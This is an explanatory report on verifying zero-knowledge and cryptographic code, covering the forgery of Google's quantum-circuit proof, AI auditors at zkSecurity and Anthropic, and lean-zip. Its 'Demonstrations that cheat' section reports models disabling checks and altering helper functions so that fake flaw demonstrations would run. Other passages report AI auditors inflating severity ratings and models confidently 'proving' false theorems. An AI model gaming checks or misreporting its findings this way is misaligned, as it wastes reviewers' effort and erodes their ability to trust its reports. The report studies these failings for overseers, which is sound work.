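
### Axiom's correction

Axiom first claimed, in its July 27 account, that the flaw had been present since StarkWare released the code publicly and that zkSecurity's audit had missed it. zkSecurity objected, and Axiom went back to the version the auditors had examined. In that version, the sum entered the transcript, and both the comparison of lengths and separate constraints tied the sum to its table. The flaw appeared about eleven months later. Axiom withdrew the claim in August and published a correction.

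The specialists never saw the flawed code. The original account implied that they had overlooked the error for nearly a year before an AI system found it, which made Axiom's product look better. The corrected account is good evidence that an AI auditor can find a serious new flaw quickly, but little evidence of whether the auditor is better than human reviewers.

Axiom's two claims also needed different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the flawed version could run the verifiers on the false proof and see them accept it. To learn whether the auditors had missed the flaw, somebody had to compare that version with the July 2025 one. Demonstrating a flaw doesn't show when it was introduced, which an overseer also needs to know when deciding whom to trust next time.

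### An audit covers one version

Auditors had reviewed both the Orchard circuit and stwo-cairo before their flaws were found. Orchard's auditors read the flawed code and missed the error, whereas a change made after zkSecurity's audit introduced the flaw in stwo-cairo. The label "audited" fits both cases, so an overseer has to ask which version the auditors read and what has changed since.

Some developers make this easier to find out by recording the audit status in the source file. In Aztec, another zero-knowledge system, the header of *recursive_verifier.cpp* identifies the version that an internal auditor reviewed and lists external audits as not started. The header does not update automatically when the code changes, but readers can compare the version it lists with the current one.

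Auditors can also return to review only the changes. In a 2026 audit for Axiom, zkSecurity examined the differences between two versions and listed later changes one by one. This costs less than a new full audit, but the reviewer has to understand how each change affects the unchanged code. Someone who did not know what the length comparison in stwo-cairo protected could have mistaken its removal for harmless tidying.

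zkSecurity's report from 2025 had explained what it protected. But developers can overlook a paragraph in an old report, whereas a failing test is hard to ignore. StarkWare could have turned the paragraph into a negative test, which submits a proof with the wrong number of sums and requires the verifier to reject it. The refactor would probably have made that test fail, or at least forced somebody to rewrite it and consider why it was there.

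Sun recommends extending formal verification to more of each system and using AI auditors to check the rest continuously. Repeated automated audits suit code that changes often, because they can start as soon as a new version is ready. But the quick discovery in stwo-cairo was partly luck, because Axiom happened to test its auditor on a competitor's code within days of the refactor. To rely on these audits, an overseer would need to know that one starts with every change and finishes before the new version goes into use.

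## Google's proof about a secret quantum circuit

Axiom could find the flaw in stwo-cairo because the code was public. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI and co-authors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation announced a quantum circuit that could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum with far fewer resources than earlier designs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) keeps the circuit secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it exists.

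On April 17, the security firm Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The firm had made a proof of even better figures than Google's, and Google's verification software accepted it, although the design behind it could not run on a quantum computer.

### What Google claimed

Bitcoin and Ethereum users sign transactions with keys on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. The public key is a multiple [k]g of a fixed point g, and the private key is the number k. A large quantum computer could find k with Shor's algorithm. Most of the computation in Shor's algorithm is adding points on the curve, and Google developed a better quantum circuit for this step and kept it secret.

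A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits (qubits). It is not a circuit in the sense of a list of constraints. The number of qubits determines how large a quantum computer has to be, and the number of Toffoli gates, an expensive type of gate, largely determines how long it has to run. Babbush and colleagues gave upper limits for two versions:

| Version | One point addition | Entire attack |
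|---|---|---|
| Low-qubit | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates |
| Low-gate | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |

The zero-knowledge proof covers only single point additions. The figures for the entire attack come from a published method that uses 28 point additions, each with 3 × 2^16 extra Toffoli gates to look up the point to be added. For the low-qubit version, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million Toffoli gates, which is within the stated 90 million. Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the attack in minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about hardware and error correction, which the proof does not cover either.

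The team withheld the circuits because it feared that they would help attackers. But Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, argue that publishing estimates without evidence can itself damage confidence in a currency. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to avoid both problems. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first responsible disclosure of a new vulnerability using such a proof. Succinct makes SP1, the zkVM that Google used, so it benefits from the publicity.

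### How the proof worked

The quantum circuit seems to have been human work. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Google researcher Gidney writes that he found the improvement himself about a year earlier, and he does not mention AI.

To prove that the circuit worked, the team wrote a guest program that simulates it. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's belonged to a restricted class that they can simulate efficiently. The guest program did the following:

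1. It read the secret circuit and published a hash of it, which tied the proof to one particular circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
4. It counted the operations, the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and checked them against the stated limits.

If any check failed, the program stopped with an error and SP1 produced no proof. Otherwise, the program published the limits, so Google's figures are upper bounds rather than exact counts. SP1 then produced a short proof that the program had run to the end. The last stage of that proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it, but no such computer exists yet.

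### What 9,024 random tests establish

Random tests cannot show that a circuit is right on every input, but Shor's algorithm does not require that. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes 9,024 independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^9024:

| Share of wrong answers | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|
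| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.192% | 1 in 34 million |
| 1% | less than 1 in 10^39 |

Babbush and colleagues conclude that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. They chose such a strict test because a dishonest team could keep altering a faulty circuit until a version passed. The test inputs depend on the circuit's data, so even a change that does not affect the circuit's behavior produces new test inputs. Retrying would be hopeless if the circuit were wrong on 1% of inputs, but feasible if it were wrong on only 0.192%.

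The last of those figures comes from a real circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition to improve point addition, which used the same kind of test and let participants search for a favorable set of inputs. The best circuit by July 26 passed all 9,024 tests but failed 0.192% of 100,000 independently chosen ones. That was still accurate enough for Shor's algorithm, but it shows that a circuit can pass every such test without having an error rate close to zero.

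There is no sign that Google searched for favorable tests, but outsiders cannot run new tests on the hidden circuit to measure its error rate. Google could have reduced this uncertainty by first publishing the circuit's hash and then letting outsiders choose the test inputs.

### A forged proof with better figures

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits gave Google's original guest program a private input of his own. The resulting proof passed Google's unpatched verification code:

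| Upper limit | Google, low-gate | Google, low-qubit | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The guest program lacked two checks. It did not validate its private input, so malformed data could make it run Toffoli gates without counting them. It also did not require the operands of an operation to be distinct, which allowed a circuit to erase information. Quantum gates must be reversible, so no quantum computer could run such a circuit.

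Ryan's circuit gave the right answer on all 9,024 tests, but it was an ordinary computation written in the notation for quantum circuits. It used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice Google's higher limit, and the program counted none of them. Ryan wrote the circuit himself, with ideas from colleagues and published papers. Trail of Bits suspects that Google's developers turned off some safety checks to reduce the computation needed to produce the proof.

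An expert would have had good reason to doubt a count of zero Toffoli gates. Point addition requires multiplying two numbers, and without Toffoli gates a circuit of this class can flip, swap and add individual bits but cannot multiply. Ryan could have chosen any limit, though. If he had claimed 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google, nothing in the published proof would have revealed the forgery.

### The proof was true, but the check was wrong

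SP1 worked correctly throughout. The seven flawed verifiers could accept a false claim about a computation, but the claim Ryan proved was true: he had an input on which Google's program finished and published those limits. The mistake was to conclude from this that he had a quantum circuit within those limits.

In Google's method, the guest program checked the quantum circuit, and SP1's verifier checked that the guest program had run. Nothing checked that the guest program's rules were right, so they were part of the trusted base. Even a complete formal verification of SP1 would not have exposed the error. An outsider had to read the guest program and check whether it would reject everything except valid quantum circuits within the limits.

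The outsider also has to know which program a proof is about. The verifying key identifies the program because it depends on the compiled guest program. Ryan's proof has the same key as Google's original proofs. The revised paper, dated April 17, lists a different key, as it must if the program has changed. Anyone still using the old software and key would accept Ryan's forged proof.

### The patch

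Trail of Bits reports that Google patched the proof and that the company's "scientific claims are unaffected". The firm understood the flaws well enough to say that they did not disprove Google's figures, but it could not confirm the figures because it had not seen the secret circuit.

The original proof became weak evidence once people knew that someone could have made one like it without any advance in quantum computing. The proof from the repaired program is much stronger evidence because it rules out both of Ryan's methods. It would still be misleading if the program had another flaw that nobody has found.

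Google also changed how the program computes the circuit's hash, so the revised paper lists new hashes. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits themselves are identical, but outsiders cannot confirm this by comparing the old and new hashes and have to rely on the team's statement.

### Circuits that anyone can test

On June 1, two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published circuits that need similar resources. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design and provides the complete code. Gidney confirmed the same day that the key ideas matched those in Google's hidden circuits.

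Ryan forged a proof within three weeks but did not learn Google's design, and the reconstruction took two months. The algorithm therefore stayed secret for longer than the few days Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs. To save time, his simulation replaces exact arithmetic steps such as addition with ordinary functions, so it would not reveal a mistake in the gates for those steps. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* presents five open circuits, four of them based on his design. The firm ran them gate by gate in Google's simulator and checked with its own tools that they clear their temporary qubits properly. One of the five circuits needs fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than either of Google's limits.

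More than 100 participants and their AI agents made further improvements in the ECDSA.Fail competition, which began at the end of May. Long and colleagues found that the agents were good at implementing and refining designs, while people provided most of the direction. An earlier paper had introduced the central technique for point addition in another setting, but the agents adopted it only after Schrottenloher showed how to apply it.

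Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, then reported a repaired circuit with no failures in 100,000 new tests. The table compares some of the open circuits with Google's:

| Circuit for point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit (hidden) | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | No failures in 9,024 |
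| Google, low-gate (hidden) | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | No failures in 9,024 |
| Inria, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.39 million | No failures in 10,000 |
| Inria, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.86 million | No failures in 10,000 |
| Trail of Bits, the one below both of Google's limits | 1,169 | 2.09 million | No failures in 9,000 |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 0.191% failed in 100,000 |
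| ECDSA.Fail, repaired | 1,419 | 1.36 million | No failures in 100,000 |

The teams count resources and test for errors in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. By October, a public circuit used 893 qubits and stayed within Google's limit on Toffoli gates, according to *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026).

### Which evidence is strongest

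The open circuits give outsiders the most reason to believe Google's figures, because anyone with the skills can count the gates, look for operations that a quantum computer could not perform and run new tests. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that these circuits closed the gap between the claim and the evidence. For point addition, this is right for people who have to decide how soon to replace elliptic-curve cryptography, since they need to know whether such a circuit exists, not who had it first. The open circuits do not show that Google had one in March. The evidence for that is the repaired proof and Gidney's statement that the designs match.

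An overseer cannot count on a reconstruction, though. In April and May, outsiders had only Google's proofs, and they later got confirmation only because the circuit did not stay secret.

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because his team had already published the main technique in a paper on another algorithm. He now thinks zero-knowledge proofs are a poor way to publish such research, because they draw attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find one. Criminals can also learn from them whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

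Google kept the circuit secret but published the guest program that checks it, with good documentation. Trail of Bits says this was the only reason it could find and demonstrate the flaws. If Google had kept the program secret too, outsiders would have had no way to discover that the original proof could be forged.

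## AI auditors at work on OpenVM and CIRCL

Trail of Bits discovered how to forge Google's proof by reading the guest program closely. zkSecurity is one of several companies that now sell AI auditors to do this kind of reading automatically. In July 2026 it published three experiments in which language models and its own auditor, zkao, searched cryptographic code for flaws. The accounts are useful because they describe failures as well as discoveries. But zkSecurity chose the projects, decided which findings to present and uses the experiments to develop zkao, so they are not an independent test of the product.

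### A missing check in OpenVM's pairing library

zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, Axiom's zkVM. As with Google's proof, the zkVM itself worked correctly, but a guest program that used the library could accept something false. A proof about OpenVM's own constraints would not have revealed this, because the library runs on top of them. The account does not mention whether people or an AI wrote the library.

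The library computes pairings, which combine points on elliptic curves into a single number. Blockchain programs use them to check signatures and some kinds of zero-knowledge proof, usually by testing whether a product of several pairings equals 1. The calculation produces an intermediate number f, then raises it to a very large power h. The product equals 1 if f^h = 1.

That last step takes a lot of computation inside a zkVM, so OpenVM's library let the prover supply helper values and checked an equation that needs less computation. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, f³ = 1 holds exactly when f is the square of some nonzero number. A program can therefore ask the prover for a number c and check that c² = f. For f = 2, an honest prover supplies c = 3, because 3² = 9 = 2. f = 3 fails both tests, because no such c exists and 3³ = 27 = 6.

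OpenVM's equation needed a second helper value, a correction factor. Novakovic and Eagen, who introduced the shortcut in a research paper, require this factor to lie in a subfield, a smaller number system inside the larger one, much as the real numbers lie inside the complex numbers. The library stored each number as six coefficients, and a number belongs to the subfield if three specific coefficients are zero. The library should have checked that those three were zero, but it did not.

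Without that restriction, a dishonest prover could get any false pairing equation accepted. An honest prover always supplies a factor in the subfield, so ordinary tests pass with or without the check. The library also contained the slow calculation as a fallback, but the program skipped it whenever the shortcut reported success. OpenVM's developers rated the flaw Critical and added the missing check in version 1.6.0.

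zkSecurity had not found the flaw at first. It began with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, using a simple prompt and then "skills", which are instructions that its experts maintain. It repeated the exercise when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. The models made accurate observations about the code and confidently labeled several of them Critical or High, but nobody could have exploited any of them.

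The firm then ran zkao for more than nine and a half hours. The tool returned many findings, and the pairing flaw stood out when staff skimmed them. They did not have time to examine every finding in depth, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate.

### Why reviewing one module at a time falls short

zkSecurity's explanation for the earlier failures is that a zkVM's parts depend on each other too much for a simple setup. Two modules can each be secure and still be insecure in combination.

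Suppose module A multiplies two whole numbers using arithmetic modulo 7. The result is right if both numbers are at most 2, because their product is then below 7, and A's documentation makes the caller responsible for ensuring this. Module B takes any whole number and returns its remainder modulo 7, which can be anything from 0 to 6. Both modules work as documented. But if a developer passes B's results to A, A will return 1 instead of 15 for 3 times 5. A reviewer who reads only A will assume that the caller checks the range, and a reviewer who reads only B has no reason to think that the range matters.

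Popular coding agents tend to divide a large review by folder. A main agent gives each folder to a subagent, which reads the code and returns a list of flaws. This suits a library of separate cryptographic methods. In a zkVM, according to zkSecurity, a subagent should instead report what a module assumes, what it leaves to its callers and which conditions it relies on without stating them. Such reports are hard to write because a short one may omit the detail that causes the flaw, while long ones can exceed the amount of text that the main agent can consider at once.

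The pairing flaw only partly fits this explanation. Someone reading only the pairing function might have mistaken the helper values for the library's own results, though they came from a potentially dishonest prover. But identifying the missing condition also required comparing the code with the research paper. zkao found the flaw with a procedure that goes back and forth between an implementation and the academic literature on it. The plain models may have failed because they lacked this procedure or because they spent less time on the task. zkSecurity concludes that its hypothesis "held up", but one flaw in one project isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

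### Seven flaws in CIRCL

Plain models did better on CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of advanced and experimental cryptography. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) presents seven confirmed flaws, all of which Cloudflare has fixed. Opus 4.6 with the firm's skills found five, GPT-5.3 with skills found one, and zkao found the remaining one. The table shows the AI's severity rating next to Cloudflare's.

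| Flaw | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error when splitting an RSA key | Critical | Low |
| Number format too small when recombining RSA shares | High | Medium |
| Lost minus sign in an equality proof | High | Low |
| Prover could choose the security level of an equality proof | High | Low |
| No check that the messages in a combined signature differ | Medium | High |
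| Validation of a shared key could be bypassed | Medium | Medium (already reported) |
| Wrong handling of "and" in access rules | Critical | Critical |

Three of the flaws came from representing numbers wrongly. CIRCL can split an RSA signing key among several people by evaluating a secret formula at each person's number, which requires raising that number to large powers. The code computed these powers in a floating-point format that stores only 53 binary digits exactly. For example, 3^34 is 16,677,181,699,666,569, but at that size the format holds only even numbers, so the result is off by one. Some people then receive wrong shares of the key, and their signatures may fail. In a related flaw, the code kept the coefficients for recombining the shares in 64-bit integers.

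The lost minus sign affected a zero-knowledge proof that two values have the same discrete logarithm. The code converted a number and its negative to the same bytes. The bug resembles the one in stwo-cairo, where a hash function gave the lists [1] and [1, 0] the same hash, but this one broke soundness.

Another three flaws were missing or ineffective checks. In a second version of the equality proof, the verifier let the prover set the parameter that determines how hard it is to forge a proof. BLS signatures from many people can be combined into one, but the basic scheme is secure only if those people sign different messages, and the BLS code did not check this. In the code for HPKE, an encryption standard, a misused operator let callers bypass validation of a shared key.

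The remaining flaw was in attribute-based encryption, in which a document's author sets rules such as "doctor and cardiology" for who may decrypt it. One wrong line in the code that handles "and" broke the access control completely. zkao found this flaw, the only one that Cloudflare rated Critical.

Chaliasos and Pham write that the pipeline produced many candidate findings, of which these seven were worth reporting. The results show that AI auditors can find real flaws in a library like CIRCL, but because the total is not given, readers cannot tell how much work it took to separate these flaws from the other candidates. Chaliasos and Pham also report that the current version of zkao consistently finds all seven. This is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar code, since the firm knew about the flaws while developing the tool.

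### Confident severity labels

The AI and Cloudflare agreed on the severity of only two flaws in CIRCL. The AI rated four higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. A developer who worked through the list in the AI's order would have fixed four flaws that Cloudflare rated Low or Medium before reaching the one in BLS signatures, which Cloudflare rated High.

The third experiment had a similar result. In *AI meets Cryptography 3*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) examine four of the 30 findings that their pipeline reported in bron-crypto, a library from Bron Labs. The AI overrated the severity of three. In one case, a function meant to check that a point lies on an elliptic curve rejected valid points and accepted invalid ones. The AI rated this High because invalid points can help an attacker extract a private key. Bron Labs rated it Medium, and its own protocols do not use that function.

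Chaliasos and Pham suspect that the model rates flaws in a library by their worst case because it has no information about which programs will use the library. Much the same seems to happen with ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) compares ratings for 27 flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source projects. The model overrated 13 and underrated one, and only one of its eight Critical ratings was still Critical after review. It gave a Critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, for example, but the project's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

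Maintainers have a reason to prefer low severity ratings, since a serious flaw is embarrassing and may earn the finder a larger bounty. But they also know better than an outside auditor how people deploy their software. An overseer can use the AI's severity rating as a guess about the worst case, but needs to know who calls the code before deciding what to fix first.

### Demonstrations that cheat

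A working demonstration seems to be better evidence of a flaw than a label. In one of its first attempts to automate triage (sorting reports into real flaws and false alarms), zkSecurity asked the model to demonstrate each flaw it had reported. If the demonstration ran, the flaw was supposed to be real.

The models were very good at writing demonstrations that ran even when there was no flaw. They disabled checks, altered helper functions, replaced parts of the system's state with invented data or ran the program with unusual settings. Some demonstrations relied on unstated assumptions. The staff spent more time validating the demonstrations than they would have spent on the original reports.

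Disabling a check to make a demonstration run is much like adding an assumption to finish a formal proof. Just as Comparator prevents a proof's author from changing the theorem, whoever tests a demonstration has to prevent its author from changing the code under attack.

A fair demonstration changes only what a real attacker could change. Axiom's auditor modified the prover in stwo-cairo but left both verifiers unchanged, and Hornby's test network applied the same rules as Zcash. An overseer who cannot follow the details can still ask someone to run the demonstration against a fresh copy of the published code. This isn't always enough, because a flaw in a library may depend on how other programs use it. In that case, the demonstration also has to include a program that uses the library realistically.

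### Ways to confirm a finding

People still make the final decision in zkSecurity's experiments. Its staff validated each issue they reported, checked whether an attacker could exploit it and handled the disclosure. They needed only a quick look at the OpenVM flaw before reporting it to the developers, because zkao had supplied a detailed report and a minimal demonstration.

Some tools, including Axiom's auditor, record their mistakes to avoid repeating them. zkSecurity has not published figures, but it says that zkao learns from findings that users dismiss and reports fewer false positives after the first few decisions in a project. Such a memory probably works best for recurring misunderstandings of the same code. It could also hide a real flaw if the tool learns from a mistaken dismissal.

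A second model can also check the first. On bron-crypto, zkSecurity used Opus 4.6 as the auditor and Codex 5.3 as an independent validator, then swapped their roles. This can remove some false positives, but the firm's staff still validated the results themselves.

A stricter approach is to let the model make suggestions and leave the verdict to a procedure with fixed rules. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *zkCraft*, apply this to Circom circuits. Their tool works in three stages:

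1. A program scores the constraints and selects a small number, typically no more than 32, that seem likely to be involved in a flaw.
2. A language model proposes changes to the steps that compute the witness, and inputs to try them on.
3. A separate procedure searches for changes that give a different public output while the constraints still hold. If it succeeds, it produces a short proof from which a developer can recover the actual values.

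This approach resembles zkFuzz, which generates its changes without a language model. A useless suggestion from the model makes the search take longer but cannot by itself produce a report. Fu and colleagues report a low false-positive rate on real Circom code.

Like zkFuzz, the tool uses the original program as its specification, so it misses cases where the program itself does the wrong thing. A separate procedure also doesn't catch flaws that the model never suggests and the search never reaches.

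### How often models miss errors

Chaliasos and Pham found that repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt soon produce roughly the same findings, so several clean reports from one auditor may all miss the same flaw. In their experience, changing how the tool divides the code and supplies expert knowledge has more effect than another run.

None of the three experiments measured how many flaws the auditors missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Researchers can measure this by planting errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for published AI papers this way. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, including 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas and 53.8% of those in cross-references. In a separate set of 60 real papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 (83.2%).

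Even with a high share of correct reports, a checker can miss many mistakes. If this checker also finds 60% of the mistakes that occur naturally, the 60 papers contained about 263 / 0.6 = 438 mistakes, and it missed about 175 of them. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Mathematical proofs pose a similar problem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI systems on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. Three standard setups repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A stricter agent that examined each step caught all 10 invalid proofs but approved only 8 of the 11 valid ones. The sample is small, and a checker that misses 10% of invalid proofs would still have a 35% chance of catching all 10.

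In one of the agent's three wrong rejections, the proof divided by matrix entries that the stated conditions allowed to be zero. The human expert had silently assumed they were nonzero, as is usual in that field. The study counts the rejection as an error, but an overseer might want to know about the assumption, since an unstated condition of this kind caused trouble in several of the circuits described earlier.

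Other papers, like *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs*, have found models too lenient. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on competition proofs with inserted errors, and their grades fell short of the agreement expected from experts. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the strongest model in a 2025 test called BrokenMath produced confident "proofs" of false theorems about 29% of the time. A model asked to prove a statement may go along with the request instead of questioning it.

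*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model, trained specially to score answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. These tests mostly concern final answers rather than proofs, newer models may well do better, and the figures can't be applied directly to circuits. But because a model can have a low rate of one error and a high rate of the other, an overseer has reason to ask for both rates, measured on similar code with the same model and setup.

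### More findings than people can check

As AI auditors improve, the people who examine their reports become the bottleneck. The largest public record comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for security flaws. Most of the published cases are ordinary programming errors, such as writing outside the intended area of memory, rather than flaws in circuits. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts on its disclosure dashboard for November 2:

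| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that seem critical or high-severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Nobody knows how many of the others are real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says some confirmed flaws have not reached maintainers because of limited capacity.

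The company also keeps a ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, relays an analysis of the ledger's 7,349 entries by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 as reported, 193 were awaiting disclosure, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Poireault describes the entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, but many of them went to maintainers without an independent check.

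The backlog is real, but the number of fixes depends on what counts as a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The trend also depends on the definition. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings since early September and just 15 new fixes. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) quoted the dashboard's patch figure in September as 421, so by that measure maintainers had patched 208 more, still far fewer than the new findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how people read these numbers.

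Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses the status "duplicate" for a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck instead treats the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Delay did make some reports redundant, though, as Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

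In October Anthropic introduced a service that lets maintainers request a scan and examine the findings themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed up and received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
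| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI was right in 41 of 45 cases (91%) if any real bug counts, but in only 5 (11%) if only vulnerabilities count. This difference helps explain why Anthropic reports a very high success rate while maintainers complain about false alarms. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He adds that curl had recently tightened its criteria for a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure.

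Even accurate reports take work. Stenberg complains that they are much too long, and although some suggested patches were almost exactly right, people more often had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when he published his account. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that reports from many sources were already overloading the main maintainers. Since October 26 the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them.

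Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects some users' advice to ignore reports made with AI, because the reports are typically accurate and a real vulnerability endangers users whoever finds it. The project also cannot apply the AI's recommendations without checking them. In the one report that was completely wrong, curl's code was already correct, and the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

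## lean-zip: a compression library written and proved by AI agents

In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proofs about it in Lean. Another AI agent then attacked the code for about 19 hours and found two flaws, both outside what the proofs covered.

### From zlib to Lean

The original zlib is a widely used compression library written in C. Its core method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter codes (Huffman coding). The zlib and gzip formats add a header and a checksum to the compressed data.

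Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude converted zlib to Lean with little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. Claude wrote a readable version that passed zlib's existing test suite, then proved its main properties. In February, a faster version and a proof that it matches the first were still in progress.

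Accounts differ on the number of agents. The programming-language researcher Kiran Gopinathan puts it at ten in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), while de Moura mentions only "an AI agent". De Moura's slides *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) describe a different project built by ten agents, so Gopinathan's number may come from that project.

People had proved a similar theorem before. Senjak (2018) wrote a compressor in Coq and proved that decompression reverses it, which was the first such proof he knew of. In his thesis, he also translated the DEFLATE standard into Coq.

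### What the main theorem leaves open

lean-zip's main theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at any compression level, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. According to de Moura, the size limit is a side effect of how Claude built the proof. The limit bounds the "fuel", a counter that runs down so that Lean can check that a computation must end. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June show a newer version of the theorem, which covers all data up to a maximum output size that the caller sets.

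The theorem is decompress(compress(x)) = x. Two functions that leave data unchanged satisfy this equation, although they compress nothing. So do two functions that reverse the order of the bytes, but no other program could read the result. If the compressor and the decompressor implement part of the zlib standard incorrectly in the same way, their errors cancel out and the equation still holds, much as a prover and a verifier that omit the same value from the transcript still agree.

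The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. In practice, decompressors receive files from other programs, including deliberately corrupted ones. The theorem would still hold if lean-zip rejected every file from another program.

No lossless compressor can shorten every input, so a specification cannot rule out functions that do nothing by requiring the output to always be shorter. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so if every output were shorter, two different inputs would share a compressed form and no decompressor could restore both. A specification must require something weaker, such as a limit on how much the compressor may lengthen its input.

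Claude also proved the round-trip property for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip. Gopinathan adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding and CRC32, the checksum that gzip uses to detect damaged data. Neither account gives the exact theorem statements, so the accounts don't show how far the theorems establish that lean-zip follows the standard. The main other evidence that it does is that it passed zlib's tests. A stronger theorem would state that the decompressor accepts every valid file and recovers the right data. Stating it would require a formal version of the standard, such as Senjak's.

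An overseer also needs to know which functions a program calls. The project's README, *lean-zip* (kim-em), describes the package as bindings to the C libraries for zlib and another format. Bindings pass the data to the C code, so the theorem does not apply to a program that calls them instead of the Lean version.

### The fuzzing experiment

Gopinathan tested lean-zip with an agent in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed all the theorems, specifications and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Removing the C bindings as well left the Lean code for DEFLATE, gzip and the ZIP and tar archive formats.

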